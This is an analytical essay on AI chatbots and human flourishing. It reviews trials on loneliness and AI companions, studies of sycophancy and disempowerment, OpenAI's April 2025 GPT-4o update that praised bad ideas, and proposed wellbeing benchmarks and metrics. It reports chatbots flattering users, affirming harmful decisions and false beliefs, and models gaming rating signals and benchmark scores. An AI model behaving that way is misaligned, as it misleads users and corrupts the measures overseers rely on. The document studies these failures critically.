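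### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

In spring 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the first large trial of how chatbots affect people's social lives, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

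By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every participant used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The finding that attracted most attention was that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern outside the trial, using automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small group of very heavy users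 had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

This pattern of more use and less benefit looks like the two-selves model, but nobody assigned people to long or short conversations. Someone who had quarrelled with her sister might talk to the chatbot more that month and also end the month lonelier, and the chatbot might still have helped. When Allcott and colleagues applied ordinary correlational methods to their own data on social media, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, which is a reason for caution here.

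The comparison between voices points the other way. The engaging voice held people's attention longest, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. At average levels of use, people who had it were nevertheless a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. A more engaging design may therefore have been slightly better for them. (Even this isn't a clean randomised result. Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, which the voice itself had affected, and the advantage faded among heavy users.)

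A newer trial does have a group that went without AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. About half had to give up AI assistants for two weeks, and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Few participants used AI for company, since 84 per cent said they used it most often for productivity.

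Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the other group. Participants without AI also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Some said they had turned to family or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an assistant, such as a recipe or ideas for work. The group without AI spent no more time working than the other group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may displace human contact even when people don't use it for company, because asking another person for help gives them a reason to talk.

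When people stopped using AI, the amount of time they had usually spent with it each day made no difference to how much less lonely they became. Those who had been using ChatGPT for more months or years benefited more from stopping. If this holds up, minutes of use are a poor guide to who is losing something by using AI. For example, a person who asks an assistant just one question a day may be missing a daily conversation with her husband as a result.

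Whether these people's lives went better depends partly on what one counts. Neither their emotional state nor a broader measure of wellbeing improved significantly. A list theorist who values relationships would still see a real gain, which a survey of how happy they felt would have missed almost entirely.

The loneliness result is also somewhat uncertain. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, who would be paid $80 if they complied. If the less lonely people were the ones who dropped out of the one-day group, two weeks without AI would look more helpful than it was. The researchers adjusted for dropouts in several ways and got similar estimates, but these adjustments can account only for differences they had measured.

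### What a companion replaces

Whether the widower gains from his evenings with an AI companion depends partly on what they replace. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to an assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard, and it was temporary, though it recurred in a week-long study.

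In another experiment, people who exchanged daily texts with a randomly chosen peer became less lonely than people who texted a companion chatbot. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and, according to the review, the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A chatbot with a good memory might do better. Even so, the experiments together suggest that companion chatbots reduce loneliness more than solitary pastimes do, but less than a new acquaintance does.

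AI companions could do harm over months by making people less likely to form new acquaintances. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship with AI predicts less interaction with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This is weaker evidence than a trial would give, since someone whose friendships are fading may turn to a companion and then feel worse for other reasons. But the review also describes a six-week study in which students given a companion designed for wellness had better general wellbeing by the end than students without the app.

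VanderWeele and Teubner think that long-term harm is likely and that companies should stop developing most or all AI companions. Their argument is plausible, since an AI partner that never needs anything could make real partners seem demanding. But their recommendation would end a product that some lonely people find helpful, because of effects that no trial has lasted long enough to measure. There is stronger evidence for a narrower worry about chatbots that always agree.

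### Flattery and what people choose

An AI system is sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested the effects of sycophancy on 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Some participants discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot that supported their views, others with one that was neutral or one that challenged them, and a further group had no chatbot. Uncritical support could do damage on the chosen topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

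After each conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than the others did, and rated the conversation as more helpful. A company that judged its product by such ratings would have chosen this version. Yet over the three weeks, these people were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a scale from 1 to 7). They spent just as much time with others, but their point of comparison seems to have changed, since they now felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew.

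The difference of 0.19 points is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this measure as exploratory, so another team should replicate the study before anyone relies on it. They found no difference between the chatbots in people's emotional wellbeing. They mostly compare one chatbot with another, so the result is evidence about flattery more than about chatbots in general.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to keep talking to. More than half (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Offering people a choice of personalities therefore may not protect them, although almost half of the participants chose a less flattering one after only a few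 minutes.

Ratings from real conversations show a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, used automated methods to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user by distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her values with the assistant's, or leading her to act against her values. For example, an assistant might confirm a man's suspicion that his family is plotting against him, or write a break-up message that the user sends unaltered.

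Severe cases were rare. An estimated one conversation in about 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which would mean 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Severe cases were less common in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use, and more common in conversations about personal matters. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Ratings fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on the advice and regretted it, but people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversations highly.

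The last group is the most worrying for anyone who relies on ratings, because people can't mark down an answer for misleading them while they still believe it. It is also the most worrying on Sumner's account of wellbeing, in which satisfaction counts only if it is informed, because a thumbs-up records satisfaction but not whether the person was informed. The study covered only these users' conversations, so it can't show how their lives went afterwards.

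### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had already released a product with this problem. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they proposed, including bad business ideas and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that in a model update it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released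 the update.

This is an example of Goodhart's law in a commercial product. OpenAI trained the model to get more thumbs-ups, which it could do by flattering users as well as by helping them. The small comparison couldn't reveal the problem because it also measured whether people liked the answers. The testers who noticed it were judging the answers by a different standard.

The failure was easy to correct because users noticed it and posted the most absurd examples, and because OpenAI had the previous version ready. A model that flattered people only slightly more each month might score just as well without anyone complaining. The participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial had no complaints about their model.

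OpenAI has since said, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), that it doesn't want to hold people's attention and cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It said it looks at whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that the product is useful to them.

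Measuring returns is better than measuring time, according to the two-selves model. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is evidence that the user expects to gain from it, while a long session may have been prolonged by the impulsive self. But a return doesn't show how much she expects to gain. The bookkeeper in the earlier example comes back whether her sessions are worth 10 to her or 1. People also open apps out of habit, which the model ignores, and people in a product trap return every day. So a company that trained its assistant to bring people back would still be optimising for a proxy for wellbeing.

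OpenAI's statement describes its intentions, and outsiders can't easily check how closely its decisions follow them. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen point out in *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) that companies have a financial motive to increase engagement, particularly as advertising enters AI assistants. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it repeated that it does not optimise for time spent.

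### From a few weeks to several decades

The longest of these experiments asked people to change their behaviour for six weeks, and we can't simply multiply the effects to predict what would happen over ten years. In the American cash trial, the benefits of an extra $1,000 a month faded while the money was still arriving, and people might likewise get used to life with or without an assistant. Some effects could also grow. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the estimated reduction in loneliness was larger two weeks after people were free to use AI again than it had been before, though fewer people answered the later survey.

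Almost all the outcomes are also self-reported, and the same trial shows how self-reports can mislead. At the later survey, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported using it much less than the one-day group did. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded use was not statistically significant. The two-week group may have come to see themselves as people who use less AI, and if so, they could also have come to see themselves as less lonely.

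The deactivation trials probably missed the people most likely to benefit from a product. Allcott and colleagues accepted only people who would leave Facebook or Instagram for $25 a week, and Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would give up AI for $40. A disabled man who depends on an assistant to run his household would have refused. Losing AI could therefore be worse for the average user than it was for the average participant.

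Ruan and colleagues complain that few studies compare using chatbots with not using them at all. Such comparisons will become harder as fewer people remain who have never used one. Paying existing users to stop is a partial substitute, but someone who stops after three years isn't in the same position as someone who never started. The person who stops may have lost touch with the friends she used to ask for advice, or may find her work harder for two weeks.

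The largest difficulty is that these trials change a few people's lives while everyone around them carries on as usual. When Zhao and colleagues' participants wanted a recipe, they could ask a mother who knew how to cook. In a society that had relied on assistants for thirty years, fewer people might be able to help or expect to be asked. A person who gave up AI while others kept using it might then become lonelier. But if everyone gave it up, people would have more reason to talk to each other, and the benefit could be larger than any trial of individuals would show.

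There is evidence about social media's effects on whole communities. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that did not yet have it. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Allcott and colleagues warn that Facebook was then a very different product, without even a news feed. ChatGPT became available across most of the world almost at once, which left no similar group of communities without access to compare. A school system could create such a group by introducing AI tutors or companions in some districts, chosen at random, a few years before the others.

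## Measures of flourishing as targets for AI systems

A school system that gave AI tutors to randomly chosen districts would have to decide what counts as success. Hours of use would be a poor measure, and a single question about happiness might not reveal that a pupil had lost her friends. VanderWeele and Teubner recommend testing AI products in randomised trials that measure outcomes with VanderWeele's twelve-question survey, which covers six domains of life.

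In a trial, the survey only measures a product's effects. It becomes a target when a company or government starts changing products to raise the scores. Anyone who sets a target has to decide how to weigh the domains against each other, because a change that makes people happier may leave them with less purpose.

### Combining six scores

Suppose two societies have these average scores, from 0 to 10:

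| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7 | 10 |
| Health | 7 | 10 |
| Financial security | 7 | 10 |
| Relationships | 7 | 7 |
| Character | 7 | 4 |
| Meaning | 7 | 1 |
| Average | 7 | 7 |
| Geometric mean | 7 | 5.5 |
| At least 3 in every domain? | Yes | No |

Much like Huxley's World State, society B is comfortable, but hardly anyone in it sees much point in what they do. Societies A and B have the same ordinary average, because B's nine extra points for happiness, health and financial security offset its nine fewer points for character and meaning.

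The geometric mean, a compromise between averaging and multiplying, gives B only 5.5. It rewards improvements to the weakest domain most, so raising meaning from 1 to 2 would add about 0.7 to B's geometric mean but only 0.17 to its average. However, because the method works with ratios, doubling meaning from 1 to 2 would exactly make up for halving happiness from 10 to 5, and few people would accept that trade. It also treats 0 as a true zero, like having no money, although 0 on these scales is only the lowest answer available.

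A floor rules out such trades below a certain level. If every domain must reach 3, B fails however happy its people are. But a floor is a poor guide on its own. A society that scored 4 in every domain would pass, while one with five 10s and a 2.9 would fail, even though its geometric mean is 8.1.

The order of the calculation matters too. Suppose half of a population scores 10 for happiness and 1 for meaning, and the other half scores the reverse. The society averages 5.5 in both domains, so it looks balanced even though nobody has a balanced life. Detecting this requires combining each person's scores before averaging across people.

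### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models, which a company can use before it releases a model. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions. Six are the domains of VanderWeele's survey, and the seventh is faith and spirituality.

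About seven in ten of the questions have a correct answer, and most of those come from existing tests. Examples include which hormone may explain why obesity raises the risk of womb cancer, and which prayer is the most important in Judaism. The rest are requests for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?"

Language models grade the advice. Each judge plays an expert on one dimension, such as a financial professional, and first decides whether the answer is relevant to that dimension. It then goes through 25 yes-or-no questions, each with its own weight. An answer gains 1 point if it considers long-term effects, 2 if it shows exceptional compassion, and up to 12 for following the principles of the dimension. It loses 100 if it would promote harmful behaviour, which wipes out everything else. Negative totals count as 0, and multiplying the positive ones by 100/32.5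 puts them on a scale that is supposed to end at 100. (The positive weights in the published list add up to only 30.25, so a perfect answer would apparently score 93.)

A model gets three scores on each dimension: one for factual questions, one for advice on that dimension, and one for answers to questions about other dimensions, when the dimension's judge found those answers relevant. For instance, if a model answers a question about retirement savings by suggesting a talk with one's family, the answer also counts towards relationships. The geometric mean of the three scores is the score for the dimension, and the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores is the model's overall score.

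Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models released between 2022 and mid-2025. They set a target of 90, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, and no model reached it. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, came last with 44. On average, the models did best on finances (81) and worst on faith (35).

| | o3 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Health: factual questions | 78 | 23 |
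| Health: advice | 92 | 88 |
| Faith: factual questions | 74 | 28 |
| Faith: advice | 43 | 35 |
| Faith: relevant answers to other questions | 25 | 17 |
| Overall | 72 | 44 |

The health scores raise doubts about the judges. Llama 3.2 1B did no better than chance on the four-option factual questions, yet the judges gave its health advice 88. They gave 79 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model that got 70 per cent of the factual questions right. Sensible general advice may not require much medical knowledge, but the judges may also be giving high scores to answers that seem caring and well-rounded, whether or not the advice is sound. Hilliard and colleagues plan to compare the judges' scores with those of human experts. Until someone does, the advice scores deserve little trust.

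Even perfect judges would see only one answer to one question. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant whether she is isolating herself. It gives an excellent reply and suggests the choir, but then chats so pleasantly for the rest of the evening that she never goes. The reply would score highly on the benchmark, which would not measure the effect of the conversation that followed. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that only a study over time could show whether a model's advice helps people flourish.

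The essay in The Gradient describes a fuller set of tests, using autonomy as an example. Developers would first test whether a model can recognise how skilled a user is, and then whether it asks her questions instead of just giving answers. They would then survey users on whether they use the model for tasks they would rather do themselves, and whether they feel more in control of their lives. The Flourishing AI Benchmark covers only the first half of this sequence, the tests of the model itself.

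### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues propose a measure called Return on Flourishing. It adapts return on investment by dividing the improvement in people's lives by the cost of whatever produced it.

The calculation starts with a "state vector", a list of six scores for each person or organisation, covering physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Spiritual wellbeing includes meaning, purpose and hope, whether religious or not, and planetary wellbeing includes clean air and the survival of species. Ruan and colleagues would combine surveys with existing records, such as sickness absence, because they think surveys alone are too slow and expensive for companies that are adopting AI quickly. They acknowledge that records can be ambiguous. For example, more employees may use a counselling service because they are more distressed or because the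 service has become easier to reach.

An aggregate function then combines everyone's flourishing:

F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

Here F₁ is the first person's flourishing and w₁ is the weight it receives. A government that cared most about people who were doing badly could give them larger weights. The six dimensions need weights as well, which add up to 1. The return is

Return on Flourishing = change in F ÷ resources invested

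The formula that Ruan and colleagues print compares the later flourishing score with the earlier one. Elsewhere they ask for a better comparison, with the counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a firm spends £1 million on AI for 2,000 employees, and their average flourishing score rises from 6.5 to 6.8 over a year. The before-and-after comparison gives a gain of 0.3 points per person, or 600 in all. If the average also rose from 6.5 to 6.7 in similar offices without the AI, then the AI added only 0.1 points per person, or 200 in all, a return of 0.2 points per £1,000.

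A ratio of benefit to cost can favour projects that are cheap but trivial. A £1,000 project that gains 2 points has twice the return of a £1 million project that gains 1,000 points, though the larger one does 500 times as much good.

The weighted sum also allows the trade-offs in the example of the two societies. With weights of 25 per cent each for happiness and health, 20 for financial security and 10 for each of the others, society B scores 8.2. A policy that turned A into B would therefore appear to be a success. To prevent this, Ruan and colleagues would normally approve or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

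- The return is positive compared with the counterfactual.
- No important dimension falls below a floor that people agreed on beforehand.
- No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
- No feasible alternative design does better.

They illustrate this with an imaginary company that introduces AI into about 2,000 customer-support and office jobs. It phases the system in over twelve months, so teams still waiting for it serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the workers have less autonomy and financial security, see less of their teams and find less meaning in their jobs. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the five conditions, the company would have to redesign the system and then measure the results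 again. The redesign might include guaranteeing jobs or retraining, leaving real decisions to people, and sharing the gains through higher pay.

Ruan and colleagues propose a formula for a reward function, the score that an AI system learns to maximise. It adds flourishing to profit or engagement, each with its own weight. However, nobody has tried the method in a real company, and the researchers say that no field trial has validated it, that they have no empirical basis yet for the weights, and that it is not ready to be used this way. The formula sets no minimum levels, so an AI system that maximised it could accept a large loss of meaning in return for enough profit. Protection against such a loss depends entirely on the people who decide whether to use the system.

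### Positive alignment

Both proposals require someone to decide in advance what flourishing is. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) would leave more of that decision to users. Alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, has so far mostly concerned preventing harm. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, compare this with psychology when it mainly studied mental illness. They want AI systems to remain safe but also to support "user-authored" flourishing, in which each person decides what a good life is for her.

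For example, the bookkeeper might tell her assistant in January that she wants to sing in a choir by the summer and reconcile with her brother. It would help her find a choir and remind her of these goals on evenings when she would rather talk. Laukkonen and colleagues call this consented guidance, and contrast it with a system whose makers choose the goals. In terms of the two-selves model, the assistant follows her reflective self's instructions even when her impulsive self objects.

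They don't offer a formula, because they think no single reward signal can capture flourishing. They suggest following users over long periods for evidence of success, and looking in the meantime for early signs such as a growing sense of autonomy, competence and connection with others. They also propose "scaffolded success", in which an assistant helps someone finish a task while teaching her to do it without help. This would be fairly easy to test. If the assistant helps the bookkeeper write to her brother this month, she should find the next letter easier to write by herself.

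It is less clear what the assistant should do in November, when she tells it to stop mentioning the choir. She may have given up out of laziness or discovered that she dislikes singing. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open the question of when a system may resist a person's stated wishes. One partial solution would be for such instructions to expire after a few months unless she renews them on a day when she isn't tired.

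The approach also inherits the problem of adaptive preferences. If the bookkeeper no longer wants anything beyond pleasant, arranged days, an assistant that follows her idea of a good life will provide them. Laukkonen and colleagues reject the view that any preference is as good as another, but give no test for which ones an assistant should question.

Some users also have no say in the goals. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in which independent organisations sell sets of values for AI systems. A parent could buy a package for homeschooling, and the child would grow up with it without having chosen it. A community like the monastery could use such a package to give every child a patient tutor that never mentioned life outside.

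### Goodhart's law again

A broad measure is harder to game than a single score, but people and systems can still game it. A company could train a model to mention family, community and long-term effects in every answer, which would probably raise the model's benchmark score even if its advice got no better. Surveys have a similar weakness. Even when a survey has twelve questions, the same person answers them all, so one mistaken belief can affect every answer. If an AI assistant convinced a user that her life was going splendidly, her ratings of happiness, meaning and relationships might all rise.

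The essay in The Gradient recommends that developers use many different measures, revise them as they fail, and avoid training directly on any of them. The last recommendation seems the most important, given what happened when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' ratings. A company could use one set of measures in training while an outside auditor used another. The auditor's set could include measures that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as how often the bookkeeper sees her brother.

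But the same essay favours wellbeing benchmarks partly because developers compete to do well on them. That makes a benchmark a target even if nobody trains on it, because companies will tend to release whichever version of a model scores best. An auditor would therefore need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. VanderWeele and Teubner accept that any benchmark will be imperfect and still prefer one to the present situation, in which they see few meaningful guardrails. That is reasonable as long as people keep looking for harm even when a model scores well.

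### Choosing the weights

The weights that gave society B a score of 8.2 favoured comfort. If character and meaning each count for 25 per cent, relationships for 20 and the other three for 10 each, B scores 5.7, even though its people's lives are the same. No survey can show which set of weights is right.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark gives faith the same weight as health. The geometric mean of o3's other six scores is 78, and including faith lowers its overall score by six points. VanderWeele himself regards religious community as one route to flourishing, not as one of its basic components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, found that active churchgoers tend to flourish more in other parts of life. If churchgoing causes that difference, this is a reason to treat it as a means to flourishing, and the other six dimensions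 would already reflect its benefits. Their better reason is that many believers consider a relationship with God part of a good life itself.

An atheist will disagree, and may be alarmed that an answer earns a point for persuading the user to act in line with the dimension being assessed. For faith, this seems to reward a model for promoting religion. Leaving faith out isn't neutral either, since it gives no weight to something that billions of people value. Hilliard and colleagues also acknowledge that their judges were trained mostly on English-language text and may misinterpret ideas of wellbeing from elsewhere.

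Publishing the score for each dimension lets readers apply their own weights. Testing the result under several sets of weights, as Ruan and colleagues require, helps when every set leads to the same conclusion. When the conclusions differ, as they do for society B, somebody has to choose which weights to use, and Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to take part. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project set some precedent when they asked about a thousand members of the public to draft principles for a language model. Laukkonen and colleagues report that the resulting model was less biased and performed as well on standard tests. A vote can still impose the majority's ideal on everybody else. Minimum scores for each dimension may be easier to agree on than weights, because people who rank meaning and comfort differently can all object to a society that almost entirely lacks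 one or the other.

### Measurement and surveillance

Ruan and colleagues would draw on health records, workplace data and signs of how often people meet, some of it in real time. An employer or government with all this would know a great deal about people's private lives. Some of the data might also be unreliable, because an employee who suspects that her manager will read her answers has reason to say she is fine. In the imaginary company that Ruan and colleagues describe, individual answers stay confidential and the employer sees only combined results. This protects people much less in a team of four than in a department of 200, because it is easier to guess who gave which answer.

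Much of the surveillance is unnecessary for evaluating a product, because only volunteers in a trial would have to share information about themselves. People's answers on a scale from 0 to 10 typically differ by about two points, so a trial with 1,000 volunteers in each group could usually detect an average effect of a quarter of a point.

Positive alignment gives users more control over the goals, but it carries a larger risk to privacy than an occasional survey because adjusting a product to each person's life requires information about that person. An assistant that supports the bookkeeper's plans for years has to keep a record of her quarrel with her brother and the evenings when she gave up. She could store this record on her own device and delete it when she liked, but a company that relied on advertising would have a strong incentive to keep a copy.

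### Paternalism

The essay in The Gradient warns that if a measure leaves out autonomy, optimising it might produce systems that make people happy by taking decisions away from them. VanderWeele's survey leaves out autonomy, so a company that used the survey as its only target would run this risk. Amodei's "puppeted" person could score highly on nearly all of the survey's questions. Adding a question about autonomy would improve the survey, though a skilful system might learn to make people feel free when they are not.

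Governments raise a further problem, because citizens can't easily switch to another. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Chinese law already requires generative AI to conform to "core socialist values" as the Communist Party defines them. They conclude that any attempt to define the good life centrally ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. This is too strong, since governments have pursued longer lives and cleaner water for more than a century, and many remained democracies. But those goals leave people free to decide what to do with their health, whereas a target for meaning or character concerns what they decide.

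Defenders of flourishing measures can reply that companies already influence how people live. An app designed to maximise use affects its users' friendships whether or not anybody measures the effect. This is a good argument for measuring flourishing, but it doesn't justify maximising it. If a trial shows that a feature makes people lonelier, a company can remove the feature without deciding how they should spend the time they get back. A company that tries to raise every user's score has to decide what each person's life lacks and push them towards it. A user might be glad to lose a feature that kept her up until two in the morning, and still resent an assistant that decided, without asking her, that she ought to have more friends.
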